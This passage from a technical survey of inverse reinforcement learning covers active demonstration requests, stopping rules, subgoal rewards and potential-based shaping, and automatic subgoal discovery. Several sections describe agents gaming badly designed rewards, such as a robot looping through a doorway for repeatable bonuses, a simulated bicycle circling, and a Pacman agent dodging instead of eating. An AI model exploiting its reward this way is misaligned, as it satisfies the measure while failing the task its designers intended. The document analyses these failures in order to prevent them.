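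$$\mathrm{EIG}(s_0)=\mathbb E_{r}\,\mathbb E_{\tau\mid r,s_0}\big[\log p(\tau\mid r,s_0)-\log p(\tau\mid s_0)\big].$$

The first term inside the brackets measures how well one particular reward $r$ predicts the trajectory $\tau$. The second measures how well the program predicts it by averaging the predictions of all the rewards that are still possible. In the jail square, every reward predicts the same random moves, so the terms are equal and the gain is zero. The gain is positive at a fork where one reward makes the expert go left 90% of the time and another, equally likely reward makes the expert go right 90% of the time. The action there has an entropy of only 1 bit, but seeing it yields 0.53 bits about the reward.

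The program cannot calculate these averages exactly, so it estimates them by simulation:

1. It samples 20 rewards from its current beliefs.
2. For each reward and each possible starting square, it simulates two expert trajectories.
3. It calculates how probable each trajectory is under its own reward and, on average, under all 20.
4. It averages the differences between the logarithms and requests a demonstration from the square with the highest result.

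On a 6×6 grid, this takes about 1,400 simulated trajectories per request. Many start at clearly uninformative squares, so Bajgar and colleagues also tried Bayesian optimisation, which runs a few simulations for every square, then more where the estimated gain is high or still very uncertain. On a 7×7 grid with random rewards, the basic method needed about twice as many simulations to match Bayesian optimisation. Choosing a square took around 7 seconds and updating the beliefs about the reward took another 20, so a person would wait nearly half a minute between requests.

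On both grids, this rule left less uncertainty about the reward and produced better policies than random requests or two entropy-based rules. In the later paper, Bajgar and colleagues report that the program learned an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs on the grid with the jail.

A demonstration can reveal a lot about the reward without improving the robot's behavior much. A robot that already knows to avoid lava gains little from learning exactly how bad lava is. The later paper therefore adds a rule for choosing requests by how much they would reveal about possible mistakes in the robot's current policy, with more weight on squares the robot is likely to visit. On a 10×10 grid with only two starting squares, this rule eliminated the policy's losses by the 50th request, while the rule based on information about the reward lagged behind. When the robot could start anywhere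 on an 8×8 grid, the two rules did about equally well. A robot that always crosses the same rooms is more like the one with two starting squares.

The calculation depends on the model of the expert, and real people may not behave like the model. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards*, the program often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert moved at random in these mazes, which showed that no reachable square was better than another. A person given such a maze might reasonably stand still or assume that the program was broken.

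### How much to request at once

Each request in Bajgar and colleagues' first paper produced a whole trajectory, whereas in most earlier methods it produced a single action. They argue that driving for a while in a simulator is more natural for a person than labeling unrelated snapshots. The program learned more from one trajectory than from one action. But the trajectories averaged 8.8 steps, and the program learned more from that many separately chosen actions than from a trajectory. This makes sense because a trajectory includes steps that the program would not have selected.

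A partial demonstration between two subgoals might be a good compromise. Suppose that only four squares in the 20-step subtask are informative, and that before each answer the person needs some time to understand the situation. If this takes as long as demonstrating 10 steps, the costs are:

- $4\times(10+1)=44$ for four separate actions;
- $10+20=30$ for the partial demonstration;
- $10+40=50$ for the full route.

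If understanding the situation took only as long as 2 steps, the four actions would take the least time, at 12 steps compared with 22 for the partial demonstration. The two would take equal time if understanding the situation took as long as a little over 5 steps.

This argument is an inference, not an experimental result. Bajgar and colleagues' later paper includes a test with trajectories of at most five steps, but the test compares ways of choosing the starting square, not different lengths, and the five-step limit is unrelated to subgoals. *A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying* (Ijju, 2023) mentions a closer match, in which the program gives the person several states to pass through as waypoints.

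### Asking where a mistake would cost most

An uncertain program can ask about the states where its policy could do the most damage. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) finds these states using value-at-risk, a measure from finance. The program samples rewards that fit the demonstrations and finds the best policy for the most likely reward. For each state and each sampled reward, it calculates how much that policy would lose compared with the best policy for the sampled reward. It then takes a high percentile of the losses for each state, such as the 95th, and asks about the state where this value is highest.

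Suppose the program samples 100 rewards. From one square, the robot's policy loses 20 under all of them. From another, it loses nothing under 90 of them and 100 under the other ten. The second square has a lower average loss, 10 instead of 20, but its 95th percentile is 100, so the program asks about it first. If the policy lost 100 under only four of the rewards, the 95th percentile would be zero and the program would ignore that loss. The rule therefore gives weight to an unlikely large loss only if it occurs under at least about 5% of the sampled rewards.

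Brown and colleagues' rule also avoids questions about losses that no policy could prevent. In one grid, every route from the right-hand side crossed a blue square. A rule based on action entropy kept choosing questions about that side, while the value-at-risk rule switched to a yellow square that the robot could avoid. In another grid, random requests needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst loss below 0.01.

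Bajgar and colleagues point out that the rule can still select the wrong place to ask. A large loss from one square may result from a bad choice several moves later, which a question about the first move would not reveal. A partial demonstration would be less vulnerable to this problem because it might continue past the point where the bad choice occurs.

Brown and colleagues also tested questions in which the robot shows an attempt and the person marks the good and bad parts. An existing method based on information gain learned more from each question, but it took over 14 minutes to prepare one, compared with a hundredth of a second for the value-at-risk method. The value-at-risk method is probably more practical for someone who has to wait for each question, even if they have to answer more questions.

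### When to stop asking

Value-at-risk also provides a stopping rule. The program stops asking when value-at-risk is below a chosen threshold in every state, which means that a large loss is unlikely from any starting point, by the program's own estimate.

Choosing the threshold is difficult because rewards have no natural unit. Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the loss by the return of the best policy, so that the threshold becomes a percentage. This fails when returns are negative. If each step gives a reward of −1, the best policy might have a return of −20 and the learned policy −22. The loss is 2, and dividing it by −20 gives a meaningless −10%. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) instead divides the loss by the difference between the returns of the best policy and a random one. If the random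 policy has a return of −120, the difference is 100 and the loss is 2%.

Trinh and colleagues compare their rule with two simpler ones. The first stops when several demonstrations in a row leave the policy unchanged. That could be misleading on the 40-step route if the demonstrations repeated parts the robot already knew. The second sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy agrees with them, so the person gives demonstrations the program does not learn from. They also tested their method with real users, and report that robots reached the performance the users wanted without needing too many demonstrations or perfect ones.

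A failure rule can stop after a run of successes, but the run has to be fairly long. A robot that fails 10% of the time still has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Requiring 29 successes in a row would reduce that chance to below 5%. The longer run uses more environment steps but no human time, provided that the program can recognise success by itself.

### A limit on the number of questions

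Melo and Lopes calculate how many questions are enough under ideal conditions. Their program asks for the best action in one state at a time. It starts with a list of $|\mathcal H|$ candidate policies, each optimal for a different reward, and identifies the right one with probability above $1-\delta$ after

$$t\ge\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{|\mathcal H|}{\delta}$$

questions. The rate $\lambda$ is at most 1/4, and falls when the expert makes more mistakes or the available questions are less informative. With informative questions and an expert who almost never makes mistakes, 40 answers are enough to find the right one of 1,000 candidates with 95% probability. For a million candidates, the figure is 68. If the expert chooses each of three wrong moves 2% of the time, and the program assumes 3%, the figures rise to 123 and 209.

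The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The list is finite and includes the right candidate.
- Each candidate has exactly one best action in each state.
- The program overestimates how often the expert makes mistakes. If it assumes exactly the true rate, $\lambda$ falls to zero and the bound disappears.
- A chain of intermediate states connects any two states, and at each link at most one candidate changes its best action.

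Open rooms violate the second assumption, because moving up and moving across are often equally good. Melo and Lopes acknowledge that such ties can make the bound useless, and offer a version that looks for only one of the best actions in each state. The last assumption fails if the list includes every possible policy. An answer in one state then gives no information about any other, so the program has to ask about every state and gains almost nothing by choosing its questions carefully.

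Bajgar and colleagues' later paper proves a bound on the expected number of requests before the robot's policy is probably close to optimal. The proof allows ties and places no such restriction on the policies. For their 10×10 grid, assuming five actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is about nine trillion requests, whereas the weighted version of their rule reached the target in 50. The bound guarantees that the program will not get stuck forever, but it is too loose to help plan how much of a person's time the program will need.

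### Regular and irregular requests

A fixed schedule has the advantage of being predictable for the person. Rules based on failure tend to produce many requests early in training and fewer later, at unpredictable times. Programs that base requests on information or risk may also jump between parts of the task, so the person has to work out a new situation each time.

Most of this research uses simulated experts, which aren't affected by interruptions. Such experiments can show which rule needs the fewest demonstrations, but not whether a person would rather give five at an agreed time or three at unexpected moments. Trinh and colleagues studied real users, but they looked at the separate question of when to stop.

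A program could save its informative requests for a regular session agreed with the person. *Inferring Transferable Rewards* includes a version that chooses all the environments before it sees any demonstrations. Its theoretical guarantee for a given total number of demonstrations is just as strong if the expert gives several in the same environment, up to a limit, before the program chooses again. With HI-IRL, the robot could collect the subtasks it failed during the day and ask the person to demonstrate them all in the evening. It would learn more slowly, and some requests might be unnecessary, because one demonstration can fix several failures.

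## Turning subgoals into rewards, and how that goes wrong

In HI-IRL, naming a doorway as a subgoal affects when the robot gets help, but it doesn't attach a reward to the doorway. Other methods put the subgoal into the reward itself, in three common ways.

The simplest method is to give the agent a fixed bonus, chosen by a person, when it reaches the doorway, on top of the task reward. This is common in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the task reward is already known.

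A subgoal can also be an input feature of a learned reward. The person only says that passing the doorway might matter, and IRL estimates the feature's weight from the demonstrations, as in the example with four trajectories. The weight may be zero or negative.

Finally, each subtask can have its own reward. The robot first earns a reward only for reaching the doorway, and afterwards only for reaching the target. The size of each reward hardly matters, because only one is available at a time. But the agent has no reason to finish one subtask in a good position for the next, so a car might reach its turning point at an angle from which it can't park.

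### Why a bonus speeds up planning

*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) calculates how much a bonus can reduce planning. The theory assumes that each action on the map has one certain result and that the reward is known, so it doesn't cover IRL. It also assumes that subgoals are one-way, meaning the agent can reach each one at most once per attempt. Picking up a key is one-way if the agent can't put it down again.

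Their planner uses value iteration. It starts by giving every state a value of zero, and in each round it updates all the states at once:

$$V_{k+1}(s)=\max_a\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V_k(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. If only the goal has a reward, the squares next to it get a positive value in round 1, the squares two steps away get one in round 2, and so on. In Zhai and colleagues' example, a maze of 4×4 squares, the start is eight steps from the goal. The planner therefore needs eight rounds before the start has a positive value and the agent can follow rising values to the goal.

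Two subgoals divide this route into stretches of at most three steps. If each subgoal has a bonus, values spread backwards from both subgoals and the goal at the same time and cover the whole route after three rounds. The agent follows these values to the first subgoal, then the second, then the goal. It can't turn back for a bonus it has already collected. In general, when there is only one possible sequence of subgoals, the number of rounds needed falls from the length of the route to the length of its longest stretch, and the agent still takes the shortest path.

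On the 40-step route with stretches of 10, 20 and 10 steps, bonuses at the two doorways would cut the number of rounds from 40 to 20. But the robot can walk back through a doorway, so the program has to give each bonus only once and record which doorways the robot has passed, which adds states. Before the first doorway, the robot can be in only one room. After the first it can be in either of two, and after the second in any of the three. If the rooms are equally large, that makes six rooms' worth of states instead of three. Each round then takes twice as much computation, so the total is the same as without the bonuses.

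Zhai and colleagues' experiments provide evidence that one-time bonuses along the way to a goal can reduce the number of attempts an agent needs to learn by trial and error. The agents learned with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. In a maze with a single path, all 100 agents trained with bonuses reached the goal after 36 training episodes, compared with 10 of 100 trained without them. In a maze with keys and locked doors, 90 agents trained with bonuses reached the goal after 40 episodes, compared with 3 trained without them.

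### Losing the shortest path

When several routes lead to the goal, bonuses can make a longer route more attractive. Zhai and colleagues tested this in a maze with three routes, where agents earned 2 points for each key they picked up and each door they opened. The shortest route took 12 steps and had the fewest doors. The table shows average results for two sizes of the reward at the goal.

| Training episodes | Steps, goal worth 10 | Bonus points, goal worth 10 | Steps, goal worth 1,000 | Bonus points, goal worth 1,000 |
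|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24.7 | 11.2 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| 750 | 22.9 | 11.2 | 19.4 | 9.2 |
| 1,550 | 23.4 | 11.6 | 13.0 | 5.5 |
| 3,150 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 12.2 | 4.5 |

With a goal worth 10, the agents settled on a route twice as long as necessary. The discount factor was 0.9, so a reward of 10 is worth 3.1 if the agent reaches it on step 12 and 0.9 if it reaches it on step 24. The longer route therefore loses 2.3 points at the goal, but the bonuses for its extra keys and doors can add up to more than that. With a goal worth 1,000, the longer route loses 225 points, far more than the bonuses can add.

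Almost all the agents were reaching the goal by episode 150, but those with the larger goal reward needed many more episodes to find the shortest path. The larger reward did not slow them at first, since 71 of 100 reached the goal after 50 episodes, compared with 64 of 100 with the smaller reward. Making the goal worth much more than the bonuses therefore seems a sensible precaution, at least in small mazes.

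### Food and survival in Pacman

Zhai and colleagues also trained agents on a small version of Pacman, in which the player must eat all the food without being caught by a ghost. Eating a piece of food is a one-way subgoal, because the food is then gone. The reward was 10 for winning and −10 for losing. The table shows how often the agents won in 1,000 trials.

| Reward per piece of food | Reward per move survived | After 500 episodes | After 1,000 | After 1,500 | After 2,500 |
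|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

The food reward made learning faster but had little effect on the final result. After 1,000 episodes, the agent with a food reward of 1 won 78.0% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the agent without it. By 1,500 episodes, the agent without the reward was winning 89.5% of the time.

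Adding the survival reward did far more damage than leaving out the food reward. Pacman has to survive to win, but surviving ten more moves earns as much as winning. Zhai and colleagues report that the agent concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and the ghost eventually caught it.

### Long and short tasks

In a more recent test, *ERA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model that uses images and text to choose actions for a simulated robot. The model was trained first on prepared examples, then with reinforcement learning. In one set of tasks, it planned household chores using high-level actions such as "find a hand towel". The other set had shorter tasks in which it controlled a robot arm directly.

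The model received two kinds of reward besides the one for completing the task. It earned a subgoal reward the first time it met a condition, such as bringing the arm within a set distance of the right object. It also received a reward based on its behaviour at each step. In the planning tasks, it lost reward for actions the simulator couldn't carry out, and in the arm tasks, this reward depended on how accurately it described what it saw.

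On task types not seen in training, adding both kinds of reward raised the planning success rate from 46% to 60%. In the arm tasks, the gain was only 2.1 percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that such rewards matter most on long tasks. This agrees with the theory, since a longer task has more steps between the start and the only other reward.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The reported success rates are consistent with test sets of 100 planning tasks and 96 arm tasks, which would mean gains of 14 planning tasks and 2 arm tasks. If we treat the tasks as independent, two equally good models would differ by 14 or more on the planning tasks about 5% of the time. The difference between the two gains, about 12 points, is only 1.2 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. The two sets of tasks also differed in their actions,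 subgoals and behaviour rewards, as well as in length.

Subgoals also don't account for all of the 14-point gain. Chen and colleagues found that either kind of reward alone brought only limited gains. Their subgoals came from rules in the simulator, so the test doesn't show how well subgoals named by a person would work.

### A bonus the agent can collect for ever

Suppose that the robot earns a bonus of 1 every time it enters the doorway, and that the target is 10 steps further on and worth 10. The discount factor is 0.9, and the robot is standing in the doorway. If it walks to the target, the reward there is worth $0.9^9\times10=3.87$ to it now. If it keeps stepping out of the doorway and back in, it earns a bonus on every second move:

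$$0.9+0.9^3+0.9^5+\dots=\frac{0.9}{1-0.9^2}=4.74.$$

The best policy is therefore to go in and out of the doorway for ever. More training won't help, because the robot is maximising its reward correctly.

Lowering the bonus below 0.82 would solve the problem here, but the safe size depends on the distance to the target. If the target were 30 steps away, even a bonus of 0.1 would trap the robot. Repeatable bonuses are therefore most dangerous on long tasks, where people most want to use them.

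Zhai and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a subgoal is worth 100 and the goal only 10. The agent can stay at the subgoal by walking into a wall, and it earns the 100 again each time. They recommend keeping rewards small for subgoals that the agent can repeat, and cite the rewards for an agent that learned to play the video game Dota 2. Winning was worth 5. Destroying a tower, which can happen only once per tower, was worth between 2.25 and 4.5, while gaining gold, which happens constantly, was worth 0.006.

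The best-known real case involves a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998, quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*) rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

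### Charging the agent for going back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* how to add guidance without creating such loops. In their method, potential shaping, the programmer chooses a potential $\Phi$ that expresses how promising each state is. For each move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ in addition to the task reward. This doesn't change which behaviour is best, so demonstrations of optimal behaviour cannot reveal the shaping.

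To see how this removes the loop, suppose the doorway has a potential of 1 and every other square has a potential of 0. The robot then receives 0.9 for entering the doorway and $-1$ for leaving it. Stepping out and back in gives $-1+0.9\times0.9=-0.19$, and repeating this forever gives a total of $-0.19/(1-0.81)=-1$. If the robot walks to the target instead, it also receives $-1$ for leaving the doorway, but then receives the 3.87, for a total of 2.87. The shaping lowers both totals by exactly 1, so only the task reward affects the choice between them.

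The general proof starts from the best total reward an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, written $Q^*(s,a)$. This equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right, gives

$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb E\Big[R+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\Big].$$

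This is the same equation for the task with the added reward. The shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the best. Klassen points out that the same shift applies to any policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original one. Skalse and colleagues prove a matching result for the values used in maximum-entropy methods, so the kind of agent that maximum-entropy IRL assumes would also keep the same action probabilities.

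Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A one-time bonus can still be safe if more is known about the task, such as that only one sequence of subgoals is possible.

A potential that is high only at the doorway has an awkward side effect, because the robot pays the full charge as soon as it leaves for the target. A better potential counts the subgoals achieved so far. Klassen describes a test by Ng and colleagues in which an agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. Their potential was

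$$\Phi(s)=-\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t,$$

where $n$ is the number of subgoals achieved and $t$ is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. If $t$ is 40, each flag raises the potential by 8. The state has to include the flags collected, or the agent couldn't tell how much potential it has. Okudo and Yamada instead let the potential depend on the history of visited states, and argue that the guarantee still holds.

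### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee applies to tasks that continue for ever or end in a final state, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes. Many experiments simply stop after a fixed number of steps, and the charges may then fail to cancel. After $T$ steps, the shaping adds up to

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Suppose an attempt ends after 20 steps and the robot needs all 20 to reach the target, which gives a reward of 10. If the doorway's potential is above 11.1, the robot earns more reward by waiting in the doorway until time runs out. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every attempt fixes this. Without discounting, the theorem also requires every policy to reach the final state eventually.

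The original guarantee also requires a potential that depends only on the state and stays fixed during learning. Later researchers extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that if the potential also depends on the action, the agent has to add the potential back when choosing an action. Otherwise, the shaping can change which action it chooses.

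Preserving the best policy doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it sooner. The ideal potential is the true value of each state, but knowing those values would mean the task was already solved. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (2022) adds that some popular algorithms, including PPO, will gain little from potential-based shaping because they learn from the discounted sum of all the rewards in an attempt, in which the potentials of the intermediate states cancel.

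For IRL, the most important assumption is that the true task reward stays in place. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes methods that add to a task reward from those that replace it, and restricts the guarantee that the best policy is preserved to methods that add. IRL replaces the task reward with an inferred one, so adding potential-based shaping would preserve the best policy for the inferred reward, even where that reward is wrong.

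### Four mistakes in naming subgoals

Even people who usually choose sensible subgoals will sometimes choose a bad one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer can remove a bad bonus and retrain the agent, but in IRL the mistake may become part of the learned reward, where it is harder to find. Unless a study is named, the examples below are based on how the rewards work, not on experiments.

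#### An unnecessary subgoal

Suppose the person wrongly thinks the robot has to pass a potted plant in the corner. A one-time bonus for passing the plant will lead the robot to make the detour if the bonus is worth more than the delay, as happened with the agents in the maze with three routes.

In IRL, the mistake comes from the demonstrations. Suppose three out of four demonstrations pass the plant because the person treated it as a subgoal, and the robot would otherwise pass it in 20% of attempts. Matching the demonstrations means raising this share to 75%, which requires a reward of $\log 12$, or about 2.5, for being near a plant. In a new building with two equally good routes, the robot would then choose the one that passes a plant 92% of the time.

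The closest documented case in IRL is the failure of random subgoals on the 16×16 grid, but Pan and colleagues did not examine the learned reward or try it on another map.

#### A missing subgoal

Leaving out a subgoal usually just slows learning. The Pacman agent without a food reward, for example, caught up within 1,500 episodes. If the person forgets the second doorway on the 40-step route, the last two subtasks merge into one, and each partial demonstration of it takes 30 steps instead of 20 or 10. The demonstrations still show the robot going through the doorway, so they don't mislead the program.

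Demonstrations can mislead the program if the missing subgoal is something it doesn't observe. Suppose the robot needs a torch, which lies beside a window, and picks it up automatically as it passes. If nobody names "has the torch" as a subgoal or includes it as a feature, the program can detect only that every demonstration passes the window, and it will give the window a high reward. In a building where the torch is somewhere else, the robot may go to a window and continue without a torch.

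#### The wrong order

If the person lists the locked door before the key, the result depends on whether the robot can follow the list. If it can't reach the listed place without the key, it runs out of time and requests a demonstration, and the person discovers the mistake when they try to give one.

A list that is possible but inefficient is harder to notice. Suppose the key is 5 steps from the start and the door is 10 steps from both. Fetching the key first takes 15 steps. Going to the door, back to the key and then to the door again takes 30. A person who follows their own list will demonstrate the detour, and the program will treat it as expert behaviour. If the reward depends on which subgoals the robot has achieved, the reward can encode the wrong order, and the robot can repeat it in other buildings.

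A potential that counts subgoals in the wrong order does less harm. A robot that fetches the key first gets no credit for doing so, so it has less guidance, but the direct route is still the best policy.

#### A test that the agent can pass without making progress

The reward for the bicycle was a test of this kind, because briefly driving towards the goal didn't bring the agent any closer in the long run. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the similar example of a robot footballer that is rewarded for getting the ball and may neglect to score. Giving the reward only once limits the damage. In Chen and colleagues' arm tasks, the arm can collect the subgoal reward just by hovering near the object, but only once.

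In HI-IRL, a poor test hides a problem instead of creating a false reward. If the robot only has to come within a metre of the doorway to pass, it might stop on the wrong side of the wall, so the person would never demonstrate how to go through.

If "within a metre of the doorway" is a feature of the learned reward, it may get a high weight, because the expert meets this condition on the way through the doorway and the demonstrations don't show that only going through matters. In a building where the robot can get close to a doorway but can't go through it, the robot may then stay near the doorway. Learned scores for individual steps have a similar weakness.

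#### Limiting the damage

If a person's subgoals affect the reward only through a potential, any of these mistakes can slow learning, but none changes the best policy. This also holds in a new building, because the proof doesn't depend on where actions lead. However, the program must know the true task reward there and calculate the shaping reward from the states before and after each move.

HI-IRL can't offer this protection because its reward depends on a single state, while potential-based shaping generally depends on two. When its program fits demonstrations of a mistaken subgoal, it therefore has to use ordinary rewards, which can change what the robot does. Testing the learned reward on a second map where the person's subgoals are not on the best route might reveal such mistakes. If the robot still detours to visit them, the reward probably contains a mistake.

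## Finding subgoals without asking a human

A person who names subgoals can include a useless one, forget a necessary one or list them in the wrong order. Some programs find subgoals in the demonstrations, by looking for points where the expert's movement changes or the expert seems to switch to a new aim. Others look for places where the agent is unsure, or get a list from a language model. How much a person's subgoals add depends on how good these automatic ones are.

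### Changes in the expert's movement

Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, developed an IRL method that divides a task wherever the demonstrations show a change in movement. Despite the similar name, it has none of the interaction of HI-IRL, and the program receives all its demonstrations at the start. It works like this:

1. The program describes every moment of every demonstration with a list of features, such as a car's position and angle.
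2. It groups short stretches of movement so that, within a group, the next state is roughly a linear function of the current one. Wherever a demonstration passes from one group to another, the program marks a transition.
3. It pools the transitions from all the demonstrations and groups those that are close together. Each group becomes a subgoal, a region with a centre and a spread.
4. It adds a progress record to the state, with one yes-or-no entry per subgoal. An entry changes to "yes" only if the agent has already reached the subgoal before it.
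5. It runs maximum-entropy IRL with the progress record among the features. An agent then practises with the resulting reward.

Nobody has to say how many subgoals there are, because the grouping method estimates the number. The reward has the form

$$R=\theta_f^\top f(s,a)+\theta_s^\top v,$$

where $v$ is the progress record. Each subgoal the agent has reached therefore adds a constant to its reward at every later step.

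Krishnan and colleagues assume that the true reward is already known but only distinguishes success from failure. They use IRL to give the agent a reward that is easier to learn from, so their experiments measure success at the task, not whether the program has found what the expert wanted.

Changes in movement often mark important events, such as a hand touching an object. But a robot may walk straight through a doorway without changing its movement, then turn to avoid a chair. The method could miss the doorway and make the chair a subgoal.

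In the main test, a simulated car had to park between two others within 200 steps. Its steering was randomly off by 5 degrees in a tenth of the steps. From five demonstrations, the program found two subgoals: getting the car into position, and turning it to the right angle before reversing. After 1,250 practice attempts, the agent parked successfully 93% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that the paper does not clearly identify. Directly copying the expert's actions worked 17% of the time.

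HIRL had a larger advantage when the car could not sense its own speed, reaching 86% after 2,000 attempts while the baseline and direct copying stayed below 10%. The progress record shows whether the car is still pulling up or already backing in, which cannot be determined from position and angle alone.

Much of the benefit may come from the subgoals and the progress record rather than from IRL. A simpler version skipped IRL and penalised the agent for its distance from the next subgoal. With speed hidden, its best average reward during training was 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.96 for HIRL and 0.44 for IRL without subgoals. These figures may be unreliable, because the same table gives identical values for other measurements in two unrelated tasks.

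Practice also replaced some demonstrations. When steering was slightly unreliable, direct copying needed 40 demonstrations to match HIRL after 250 practice attempts. Five demonstrations were enough for direct copying when steering was perfectly reliable.

Krishnan and colleagues also built two tasks to show where the method does badly. In a maze with only one path, the demonstrations already showed the whole solution, and adding subgoals made learning 60% slower than with ordinary IRL. In a pinball game, every bounce looked like a new kind of movement, so the program found too many subgoals. The agent earned less reward over training as a whole than with ordinary IRL, although its best result was higher (0.72 compared with 0.42).

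### A hidden aim behind each action

Michini and How (2012) instead assume that the expert has a subgoal at every step and usually moves towards it. Their program is given the expert's actions but not the subgoals, and it searches for a set of subgoals that is no larger than necessary and makes those actions likely. Šošić and colleagues describe and extend this approach.

The preference for few subgoals comes from the probabilities the program assigns before it uses the direction the expert moved. An action shares an existing subgoal with a probability proportional to the number of actions that already have it, and gets a new subgoal with a probability proportional to a constant, $\alpha$. The number of subgoals can therefore grow with the evidence.

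Suppose a robot starts at the exit, at the west end of a corridor, takes three steps east to fetch a key, and walks back. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that there are only two possible subgoal locations, the key and the exit, and that they are equally likely. We also assume that $\alpha$ is 1 and that the expert steps towards the current subgoal 90% of the time. The table also includes a second demonstration, in a longer corridor, where the robot mistakenly takes one step back on its way to the key.

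| Steps | Explanation | Probability of the explanation beforehand | Probability of the steps under it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 east, 3 west | All six aim at the key | 1/12 | 0.00073 | 0.00006 |
| 3 east, 3 west | Three aim at the key, then three at the exit | 1/720 | 0.53 | 0.00074 |
| 2 east, 1 west, 3 east | All six aim at the key | 1/12 | 0.059 | 0.0049 |
| 2 east, 1 west, 3 east | The step west aims at the exit, the others at the key | 1/120 | 0.53 | 0.0044 |

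In the first demonstration, the explanation with two subgoals is 60 times less likely beforehand but makes the observed steps 729 times more likely, so it ends up about 12 times as probable. In the second, the two explanations are almost equally probable. The program could easily give a single mistaken step its own subgoal, because the rule ignores that the steps just before and after it were aimed at a different subgoal.

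Šošić and colleagues correct this by linking each action to another, with a probability that falls as the time between them increases. All linked actions share a subgoal, so a stray step will usually have the same subgoal as its neighbours. Another version links states instead and gives each state a single subgoal. It suits tasks where the right move depends only on where the agent is, but it would fail in the corridor, where the robot has to cross the same squares in both directions.

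They also changed how the program judges an action. In their model, the probability of choosing action $a$ when aiming at subgoal $g$ is

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,Q^\bullet(s,a\mid g)\big),$$

where $Q^\bullet$ is 1 for the best available action and 0 for the worst. (The 90% in the example corresponds to $\beta=\log 9$.) Michini and How used the unscaled values. Assuming a larger reward at the subgoal then made the expert seem more reliable, although the task was the same. The unscaled values also led the program to place subgoals in corners and along walls, where an agent tends to end up whatever it is aiming at.

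On a 20×20 grid, the new method explained a demonstration with three subgoals. It spread one of them over a large area above a wall, because any place in that area would have made the expert walk around the wall in the same way. The method cannot determine from the demonstration which place is right, whereas a person would have named it.

Another test used randomly generated tasks with 100 states and 10 actions, and an expert who chose the best action 90% of the time. When only a few states had a reward, both subgoal methods learned from less data than the alternatives, including maximum-entropy IRL. When many states had rewards, Michini and How's method performed much worse, but the version with one subgoal per state still did better than all the others.

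This result is encouraging for predicting what an expert will do, but good predictions are not evidence that the inferred subgoals are the expert's own. The method did well on a task with rewards almost everywhere, which has no obvious subgoals, by using subgoals anyway. With enough subgoals, the model can reproduce any fixed rule for choosing actions, in the extreme case by giving each state its own subgoal.

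Šošić and colleagues checked the program's subgoals directly, using eight recordings of a person guiding a robot arm by hand. They marked the subgoals in each recording, then measured how far the program's subgoals were from theirs. In most recordings, the median error was about 1 cm, or one grid square, and it was on average over 70% lower than with Michini and How's method. Errors were largest near the switch from one subgoal to the next, where Šošić and colleagues admit their own marks were somewhat subjective.

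The method needs a model of where each action leads and must solve a planning problem for every possible subgoal. It also needs a finite list of states and actions, so the researchers divided the arm's workspace into squares.

### Where the agent's estimates disagree

People may not know where an agent will get stuck, and the two methods above choose subgoals without using information about the agent. *Curricular Subgoals for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that chooses subgoals based on what the agent has learned so far.

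Their agent has five neural networks that separately estimate how much reward will follow an action. The program goes through an expert's trajectory from the start and measures how much the five estimates disagree at each state. The next subgoal is the first state where the disagreement is more than five times a running average. The agent practises reaching that state, and then the program looks for a new one. Training can stop when no state exceeds that threshold.

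Because the running average gives 80% of its weight to the latest state, this rule detects only sudden increases. If the disagreement doubled at every step, it would stay at about 2.25 times the running average, and the program would never choose a subgoal.

The agent receives one reward for moving closer to the current subgoal and a second, learned reward, which the program adjusts so that training makes the agent's actions more like the expert's. Liu and colleagues describe the first reward as potential-based shaping, which is guaranteed to preserve the best policy when added to the task reward. Here it replaces the task reward, so the guarantee does not help.

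They tested the method on four simulated driving tasks, with 25 expert trajectories from a planning algorithm. The table shows how much of the route the agent completed on average, compared with the best of six other imitation methods, none of which used subgoals.

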